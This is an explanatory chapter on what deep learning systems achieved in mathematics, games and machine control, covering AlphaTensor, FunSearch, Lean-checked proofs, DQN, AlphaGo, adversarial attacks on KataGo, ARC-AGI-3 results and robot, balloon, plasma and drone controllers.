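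Adding irrelevant remarks to math questions made language models less accurate. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than 65 percentage points, and o1-preview, one of the strongest models of 2024, also became significantly less accurate.

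Word problems usually mention only what matters, so a hurried pupil might also subtract an irrelevant number. But this mistake is serious in practice, because real requests are full of irrelevant detail. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that language models could not do genuine logical reasoning at all. The proofs of 2026 make that general claim hard to defend, though it may have been reasonable for the weaker models they tested.

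Accuracy fell more steeply in long multiplication. In their 2023 paper *Faith and Fate*, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied 59% of pairs of three-digit numbers, 4% of pairs of four-digit numbers and no pairs of five-digit numbers. The written method takes nine one-digit products for three-digit numbers and 16 for four-digit ones. If each product had the same risk of error, accuracy would have fallen only to about 0.59^(16/9) = 39% at four digits, so GPT-4 evidently did not apply the method reliably. A model can avoid this problem by writing a line of code and having a computer do the multiplication.

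### Matrix multiplication as a game

In the second approach, the system can be unreliable and propose millions of bad candidates, as long as a program can recognise a good one. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues described in *Nature* in October 2022, used this approach to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that make up the layers of a neural network.

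The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. Call the entries of the first matrix a, b in the top row and c, d in the bottom row, and those of the second e, f and g, h. The top left entry of the answer is ae + bg, and the other three have the same form. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

| Product | Value for (1, 2; 3, 4) times (5, 6; 7, 8) |
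|---|---|
| m₁ = (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| m₂ = (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| m₃ = a(f − h) | 1 × −2 = −2 |
| m₄ = d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| m₅ = (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| m₆ = (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| m₇ = (b − d)(g + h) | −2 × 15 = −30 |

The top row of the answer is m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ = 19 and m₃ + m₅ = 22. The bottom row is m₂ + m₄ = 43 and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ = 50. The method needs more additions, but it saves time when the entries are themselves large matrices, because multiplying those takes much longer than adding them. Matrices with 1,024 rows and columns can be split into quarters ten times, so multiplying two of them takes 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, multiplications instead of 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

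To search for such methods, a computer needs a way to represent them. The multiplication of two 2 × 2 matrices can be described by a 4 × 4 × 4 block of cells, called a tensor. Its three directions correspond to the entries of the first matrix, the second matrix and the answer. A cell holds 1 if the product of its entries from the first two matrices is one of the terms added to give its entry in the answer, and 0 otherwise, so the block has eight 1s.

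Each multiplication in a method such as Strassen's also fills a block. For example, m₃ multiplies a by f − h and goes into both right-hand entries of the answer, so its block has four nonzero cells. Only one of them, af in the top right entry, is wanted, and the other multiplications have to cancel the remaining three. Any seven such blocks that add up exactly to the original tensor give a correct method with seven multiplications. Finding a faster method means splitting the tensor into fewer such blocks.

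AlphaTensor treats the splitting as a single-player game. Each move subtracts one block and loses the player a point, and the game ends when every cell is zero. For 4 × 4 matrices, each step has more than a trillion possible moves. A neural network picks out promising moves and estimates how many more are needed, and a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, explores the moves that could follow. Adding up the blocks afterwards proves whether the method is correct for all matrices.

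Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a way to do it with 47, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which suits some work with binary data but not ordinary numbers. It also found a way to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix with 76 multiplications instead of 80, and this method works in ordinary arithmetic.

People had turned the problem into a game, allowed only whole numbers from −2 to 2 in the blocks, and generated training examples by adding up random blocks to make tensors with known solutions. AlphaTensor cut the record for 5 × 5 matrices in binary arithmetic from 98 multiplications to 96, and within days the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reached 95 with a different method. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to rewrite programs, found a method for 4 × 4 matrices of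 complex numbers that takes 48 multiplications.

### Sorting programs and cap sets

DeepMind used a similar game to shorten sorting programs. AlphaDev, which Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in June 2023, builds a program one processor instruction at a time and gets a reward for correct output and speed. It found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version, and another that sorts five numbers in 42 instructions, down from 46. It did not improve on the existing 28-instruction program for four numbers.

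The program for sorting three numbers saves one instruction by computing the smaller of A and B instead of the smallest of A, B and C. The two are equal because an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C. Such a program only compares and moves numbers, so its behaviour depends only on their order. Three numbers have 13 possible orders, counting ties, so a program that sorts all 13 correctly will sort any three numbers.

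Engineers added AlphaDev's programs to a widely used standard library for the C++ language. DeepMind reported that the library became up to 70% faster at sorting very short lists and about 1.7% faster at sorting lists of more than 250,000 items. People had chosen the task, the allowed instructions and the way to measure speed. This record, too, was soon broken, when the programmer Cassio Neri published *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

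FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in December 2023, uses a language model to write programs that construct mathematical objects. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, and no larger one exists. For n = 8, there are 6,561 possible lists, and the largest known cap set had 496 of them until FunSearch found one with 512.

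In FunSearch, a person writes one program that checks and scores cap sets and another that builds them by adding lists one at a time in order of priority. The language model writes only the function that sets the priority. FunSearch prompts the model with some of the best functions so far to write a better one, then runs the new function and saves it if it works. Most proposals are useless, and only 4 of 140 runs found a set of 512 lists, but one success was enough. To check that set, a program takes each of the 130,816 pairs of lists in it, works out the only list that would complete a forbidden trio, and confirms that the set doesn't contain it.

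The winning functions were short enough for mathematicians to read and learn from, an advantage over a bare list of 512 entries. But FunSearch works only on problems where a program can score a candidate quickly and partial success earns a partial score, and most theorems don't meet these conditions.

### Proofs that a computer checks

By 2025 language models could write long proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. In July of that year, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. People had to grade those proofs, whereas a small program can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, by confirming that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules.

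Lean proofs accompanied the largest results of 2026. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The problem is whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. According to a Live Science report that month, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it.

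On November 20 Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a stronger result in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician in this field, wrote on his blog that month that the proof was heavily assisted by AI.

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that controls how the prime numbers are distributed. It implies that for every x from 2,657 up, the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by less than √x × ln x / (8π). Below a million there are 78,498 primes, the estimate is off by about 130, and the limit is about 550. Mathematicians could already check single cases like this one, but the proof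 covers all of them.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, two groups that support Lean and its mathematical library, endorsed the proof. It has 17 million lines of Lean. The day after its release, independent mathematicians announced that several separate checking programs had accepted every step.

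A proof that has passed an exact check can be trusted without a benchmark. Researchers use benchmarks to estimate, from a sample of past answers, how often a system's future answers will be right, but here the only answer in question has already been verified. The theorem would still be true if the model had copied the proof from its training data or failed a thousand times before finding it, so leakage and sampling error don't affect whether the proof is correct. But a single proof does not show how often the model would succeed on other problems.

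As Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, experts must still confirm that the theorem proved in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. An error in a definition could result in a valid proof of a different theorem. Checking the statement and its definitions takes far less work than reading the proof, because they make up a tiny part of the 17 million lines.

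People also contributed to finding the proof. In Alpöge's account, he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematicians don't yet have an explanation they can follow. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

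## Playing games

Board games and video games are convenient for testing deep learning because the rules determine who won and a program can practise as much as the available computing power allows. In three days in 2017, one program played 4.9 million games of Go against itself. By the end of 2019, programs had beaten leading professionals at Go, poker and the team video game Dota 2. A match win is hard to dispute, but it only shows that a program can beat opponents who had little chance to study it, in one version of a game.

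### Learning Atari games from the score

Moves in a game don't come with the right answer, as labelled photographs do, and points may arrive long after the move that earned them. Reinforcement learning needs only a reward signal, which in a video game can be the score.

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) presented DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. DQN received the screen pixels, the score and the number of available actions, but no description of the game. DeepMind used the same design and settings for all 49.

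A convolutional network takes in the last four frames and produces a number, called Q, for each joystick action. Q estimates the total reward a player will collect after taking that action and then playing as well as possible. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so a point 100 steps away counts as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

Nobody knows the true value of Q, so the system corrects each estimate with one made a step later, when it has seen what the action did:

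target = reward + 0.99 × highest Q on the next screen

Suppose the network gives "move left" a Q of 4.0. The system moves left and scores a point, and the network gives the best action on the next screen a Q of 5.0. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5.0 = 5.95, the loss is (5.95 − 4.0)² = 3.80, and training moves the 4.0 towards 5.95. Over millions of steps, these corrections spread the value of a point to the earlier actions that led to it.

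This kind of training is unstable. Consecutive frames look nearly alike, so a network that learns from them in order adjusts too much to whatever is on the screen. To avoid this, DQN stores its experiences and trains on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Its training targets also depend on its own estimates, which change with every update, so it computes the targets with an older copy of the network that it replaces only occasionally. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance fell severely when the team switched off replay.

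DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 Atari games. The claim that it played at a human level is based on a comparison with one professional games tester, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%. Mnih and colleagues counted 75% as comparable to the human, and DQN reached that on 29 games. Its best results were at Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball could knock out bricks from behind.

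DQN did worst at Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored nothing. The player must climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key before earning any points. DQN explored by pressing random buttons some of the time, which almost never reached the key, so it had no reward to learn from.

The human tester had about two hours of practice on each game. DQN had 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play, according to Brain Drip, a website that explains AI methods. That is more than 400 times as much practice, but the comparison puts DQN at a disadvantage because, as Kumaran and Hassabis point out, a person starting Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall.

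Different systems later closed the gaps with humans in scores and in the amount of practice needed. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human reference score on all 57 games of a larger Atari set, but it needed up to 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play. In 2021, EfficientZero, a system from researchers in China and the United States, reached a median score above the human level across 26 games after two hours of play on each.

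### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A typical position allows about 250 moves, so a program cannot look far ahead by trying every move.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which David Silver and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2016, used neural networks to narrow its search. A policy network gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from games between strong human players until it correctly predicted the players' next move 57% of the time, and then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. A value network estimates who will win from a given position.

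The program uses these networks in a tree search, which repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position into the future. At each position along the way, it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average win estimate from the lines already explored through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and n is how many times the search has tried it. N is how many times the search has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. The following example uses invented numbers for a position with only two reasonable moves, with c = 1 and win estimates from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

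| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Average win estimate, Q | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Policy network's probability, P | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Times tried, n (N = 100) | 80 | 20 |
| Bonus | 0.7 × 10/81 = 0.086 | 0.3 × 10/21 = 0.143 |
| Total | 0.586 | 0.593 |

The search tries B next, although A looks better on average. If the new line ends in a position that the value network rates at 0.9, B's average rises to 0.471, its total becomes 0.608, and the search stays with B. If the network rates the position at 0, B's total drops to 0.566 and the search returns to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

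AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, 4–1 in March 2016. Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected move. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said AlphaGo then made a mistake on move 79, but its estimate of its chances of winning did not drop until about move 87.

### AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero

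Over the next four years, DeepMind removed most of the human knowledge from the program.

| Program | What it no longer needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games to learn from, and input features designed by Go experts | Beat the version that had played Lee Sedol 100–0 after three days of training |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Anything special to Go, such as the use of the board's symmetry | Beat leading chess and shogi programs, and won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |
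| MuZero (2019) | The rules, when looking ahead | Matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a record average on 57 Atari games |

AlphaGo Zero did not need human games because its network could learn from its own search, which usually picks better moves than the network does alone. After each game the program plays against itself, training moves the network's probabilities towards the share of the search spent on each move, and its win estimate towards the actual result. In the example above, the search was split 80–20, so the network's 70–30 split would move towards 80–20. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better training data.

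AlphaGo Zero relied heavily on search even after training. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 with the network alone. On the Elo scale, a player 400 points ahead can expect about ten wins for every loss.

AlphaZero's best-known result, against the chess program Stockfish, attracted complaints in 2017 because DeepMind gave both programs a fixed minute per move, but Stockfish was built to manage its own time. In a longer match under tournament time limits, reported in *Science* in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

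AlphaZero still needed the rules of the game, because its search had to compute the position each move leads to. MuZero learns a network, trained only to predict rewards, good moves and winners, that turns a position and a move into an internal description of what follows. This lets it plan in Atari games without being given the rules. Its average Atari score was very high, but a few enormous scores can raise an average a lot. It beat the human reference on 51 of the 57 games and scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge.

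### Hidden information and many players

In Go both players see the whole board, but in poker the value of a bet depends on cards the player can't see. It also depends on how often the player makes the same bet with a bad hand, because opponents learn to call someone who always bluffs. A good strategy therefore has to mix actions in the right proportions.

Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in *Science* in 2019, learned how often to fold, call and raise in six-player no-limit Texas hold'em by playing against copies of itself. After a hand, it calculates how much better or worse each alternative action would have done and adds the difference to that action's running total, called its regret. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the totals for folding, calling and raising are −2, 3 and 1, it calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. Pluribus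 contains no neural network, so it is an achievement of self-play but not of deep learning. Its main strategy took eight days to compute on one server.

Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a pool of thirteen who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, per hand. Human players would consider that a strong rate, but the standard error was 25 thousandths, even after the team used a method that removes much of the luck. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −1 to 97, although the win passed the team's one-sided test. Every player started each hand with the same number of chips, unlike in tournaments and most cash games.

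The video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 add hidden maps and thousands of decisions per match. They also have no turns, so a machine can win by speed alone. The restrictions that developers accepted therefore matter as much as the results.

| Program | Game | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (DeepMind, 2019) | StarCraft II, one against one | Rating above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server | At most 22 actions in five seconds, a camera view like a player's, four maps |
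| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2, five against five | Beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 | 17 of 117 characters, average reaction time of 217 milliseconds |
| Cicero (Meta, 2022) | Diplomacy, seven players who negotiate in writing | Among the top 10% of players who had played more than one game | 40 online games with five-minute turns |

An earlier version of AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in December 2018, but it could see every visible part of the map at once. When DeepMind gave a new version a movable camera, one of the two professionals beat it. The final version played anonymously on the public server under the limits in the table. Shortly before the test, the game's publisher changed the set of maps, and DeepMind chose to test AlphaStar only on the four maps it had trained on.

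AlphaStar learned first from nearly a million human games and then from a modified form of self-play. Plain self-play can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new strategy beating the last one but losing to an older one. DeepMind therefore used a league of agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of games over ten months of training. It received the state of the game as numbers through a software interface instead of from the screen, and simple scripts chose which items its characters bought. It lost to two professional teams in August 2018, when it had less training, and beat OG in April 2019. A few days later, OpenAI opened it to the public, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once, though they had only a few days to look for its weak points.

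In the game Diplomacy, Cicero combined a planning program with a language model that wrote messages consistent with the plan. Its average score was 25.8%, where an equal share among seven players would be 14.3%, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. Its success may have come mostly from the planning. In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play about two dozen more games with Cicero and found that it outplayed them on the board but was limited at persuasion and at handling deception.

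### A poor Go player that beats KataGo

KataGo, a free program by David Wu, learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an attacker trained by playing repeatedly against the Go program KataGo, whose weights were kept fixed. The attacker learned only from its own moves. In its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time it began to win.

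The first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, using 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one step of the tree search. The team estimates that KataGo is much stronger than any person at that setting.

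The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by letting it build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounding and capturing the group. A competent amateur would see the danger and save the stones. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

More search helped only a little. With ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker loses to ordinary amateurs, but without further training it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. Separately, Finbarr Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero that used 800 visits per move.

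People can learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, with no computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several leading Go programs in the same way.

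KataGo was superhuman against opponents who played normal Go. It had played an enormous number of games, nearly all against itself. Neither side in those games tried to surround a ring of stones, so KataGo got little training in judging one.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version with 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

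*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence at a later stage, along with two others, by training new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
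| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| A transformer in place of the convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences because the visit counts differ. The attackers in the third and fourth rows are also different programs. The attacker that won 81% of games needed less than 5% as much training as the defended program, but it won only 4% once the defender used 4,096 visits.

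The 91% attacker exploited a rule against repeating an earlier board position and used no ring. KataGo would needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, as if it could capture one in return, when the rule forbade the recapture. KataGo's network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves, so it had the information it needed to avoid the loss.

Wu suggested that convolution caused the weakness, because small filters learn to judge a group piece by piece and so fail on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch to roughly the level of top professionals, and it beat professionals in two of three games. It still lost to ring attacks, including in 2.5% of games against the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo. They consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, because a program whose opponents all share its weaknesses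 never has to correct them. The league training used for AlphaStar might help, but they did not try it.

Every defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on, but new rings caused difficulty even when they differed from old ones in ways that barely matter to a person. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so collecting enough variations takes a lot of it. A more computationally intensive repair may still be possible, and the tests ended in mid-2024.

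### Small changes in the game

Game-playing systems can fail even without a clever opponent. Most Atari systems were trained and tested on the same game, so the usual test could not distinguish skill from memorisation. The games also respond identically to the same button presses made at the same moments, so a memorised sequence of presses can score well. In 2017 Marlos Machado and colleagues recommended that the game randomly repeat the player's previous action a quarter of the time, which makes a memorised sequence unreliable.

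In 2017, Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious trained a network to play Breakout well, then changed the layout slightly, for example by raising the player's paddle. The network failed at the altered game. Shani Gamrian and Yoav Goldberg reported in 2018 that a trained Breakout system also failed after visual changes that did not affect play, such as a few coloured lines in the background. Training it further on the altered game took longer than training a new system from scratch.

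In Pong, the player and a computer opponent hit a ball back and forth, and the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down. In 2024 Quentin Delfosse and colleagues found that a trained system had learned a shortcut, relying on the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. When they changed the opponent so that it stood still after each hit, the system's play collapsed, although the game had become easier for a person.

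Training on a larger variety of levels helps game-playing systems handle new ones. OpenAI built the platform game CoinRun in 2018 to study this, with a program that generates as many levels as researchers want, with different layouts and backgrounds. Systems that trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had practised, and a small gap remained even at 16,000. Variety helps only with the features that vary in training. In ordinary CoinRun the coin always lies at the far right end, and when Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved it elsewhere, systems often ran past it to the end of the level. Engineers who train robots in simulation vary colours, friction and layouts to prepare the robots for new conditions.

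### Unfamiliar games in 2026

General-purpose language models can now learn a new game while playing it, without any change to their weights, which none of these systems could do. The organisers of Chollet's puzzle contest launched the main test of this ability, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It has hundreds of turn-based games, made by human designers, that give the player no instructions, rules or goals (ARC Prize, 2026). At each step, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and chooses an action.

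A system's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions it needs on each level compared with people who had never seen the game, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. A system gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline. The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public and is the median number of actions among those who finished the level, so it leaves out people who gave up.

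When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark launched, the leading models scored below 1%. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 7.78%. The model had also completed Pokémon FireRed, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but players have published many complete guides to that game. The two settings in that title let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense a long history instead of losing it.

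In the same month, Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games with two of Anthropic's models. Their software had the models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. MuZero plans in a similar way with a learned network, but here the model of the game is readable code and takes one session to build.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's unpublished games with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. It scored 62.7% under the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a run with preserved reasoning, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. DQN, by comparison, needed weeks of play to learn each Atari game.

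Other leading models followed within weeks. The scores in the first column come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and those in the second from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Best reported score | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Cheaper models are far behind. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%. ARC Prize also notes that the games are fully predictable and have fixed goals. The models can take as long as they like over each move, and no opponent adapts to them, so a perfect score does not show how well they would play StarCraft or do against someone who had studied their play.

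## Controlling robots, vehicles and industrial equipment

A program learning a board game can lose a million practice matches without damaging anything, and the rules of the game are known exactly. But a robot hand, a car or a fusion reactor can break, and its makers know its physics only roughly. Between 2015 and 2023, deep learning systems controlled a few such machines very well under narrow conditions. Several companies had promised that by about 2020 they would have cars that could drive themselves anywhere, but none had delivered one by 2023.

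### Errors that add up

A controller's actions change the situation it faces next, so its mistakes carry forward, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph does no worse on the next. If a task takes 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the task, the task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising the success rate per step to 99.9% raises the task's success rate to about 90%.

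A mistake can also make further mistakes more likely. A network that learned to steer by imitating careful drivers was trained on few examples of cars partly off the road, so it may fail to steer back. If it errs on 1% of steps in familiar situations and on every step after its first error, it will make an average of 37 errors over 100 steps, compared with one if it always recovered immediately. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that the errors of an imitating system can, at worst, grow with the square of the number of steps. A controller that detects and corrects its errors avoids much of this growth.

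Testing is also slow, because a real machine can't run faster than real time and the most important failures are rare. In 2013 about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet of driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher.

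### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

Simulation gets around the shortage of trials, but a network can learn to exploit details of the simulator that differ from reality. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a network to turn a simulated cube in a simulated five-fingered hand. To deal with the differences, they randomly varied the friction, gravity, sizes and delays, so that the real hand would be just one more variation.

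Choosing the ranges by hand takes a lot of work, so the team automated it. Training starts with a single set of values measured on the real robot. The program then tests the network at the edge of a range. For example, if friction varies between 0.9 and 1.1 times the measured value and the network does well at 1.1, the limit might move to 1.2, but if it does badly, the limit moves back. The network also has a memory, and the team believes it learns to work out during an attempt how the cube in its hand behaves.

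They compared methods on a simpler task, turning a block to one requested position after another, up to 50 in a row.

| Training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Ranges widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Ranges widened automatically, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two rows are almost equal in simulation and far apart in reality, so a simulated score is a poor guide to performance on the real machine. Each real score comes from only ten attempts. The camera network showed a similar gap when its training pictures had no random variation. It misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation and by 129° on the real cube. With variation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

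An ordinary program computed the moves to solve the puzzle, and the network controlled the hand that carried them out. The network practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. The final test counted each quarter-turn of a face and each flip of the whole cube as a step.

| Scramble | Steps needed | Solved, with sensors inside the cube | Solved, with cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 22 | 60% | 20% |
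| Full | 43 | 20% | 0% |

If the steps were independent, a 20% success rate over 43 steps would mean each step worked about 96% of the time. The hand was therefore fairly reliable at single moves but not at the whole task. The 20% figure comes from two successes in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

### Balloons, plasma and racing drones

In three other projects the controller worked well, partly because the developers had fixed most of the conditions in advance.

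Google's sister company Loon used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. A balloon can stay near a place only by rising or sinking to a height where the wind blows the right way, and it knows the winds above and below only roughly. Marc Bellemare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in December 2020 that they had trained a network to choose every three minutes whether to rise, sink or stay, using simulated flights through reconstructed past winds with random changes added. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, balloons under its control spent 79% of the time within 50 kilometres of their target, compared with 72% for Loon's existing program. The task was easier because the team had fixed the goal, the radius and the three possible actions, and because decisions were slow and a balloon that drifts off can often come back. Loon closed in 2021 for commercial reasons.

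Fusion researchers use magnetic coils to keep extremely hot gas, called plasma, away from the walls of a ring-shaped machine. In February 2022 Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne described in *Nature* a network, trained only in simulation, that set the voltages of all 19 coils 10,000 times a second. If each decision had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of losing the plasma, it would survive a full second only 37% of the time. The plasma survived because the network used each new measurement to correct small errors before they grew.

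The network held the plasma in several shapes and also controlled two separate plasmas at once. The researchers had chosen the shapes and currents beforehand and trained a new network for each experiment. A conventional controller started the plasma before the network took over. Experiments on the machine last at most about three seconds. The result demonstrated control of the plasma's shape, but the machine was not producing useful energy.

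In August 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues presented Swift, an autonomous racing drone, in *Nature*. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions on one indoor course of seven gates. It also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. A drone exactly as good as its opponents would win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time, so the results support calling Swift "champion-level" more than "superhuman".

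The course, gate positions and lighting were the same in training and racing. The human pilots had a week to practise on the course with the same kind of drone. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, against about 220 for the people, and measured its own acceleration, though its camera had a lower frame rate than theirs. It did not account for its opponent, and four of its ten defeats came from collisions with the other drone. To make the simulator realistic, the team first flew the real drone, measured how its flight differed from the simulation, and added those differences to the simulator.

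### Self-driving cars

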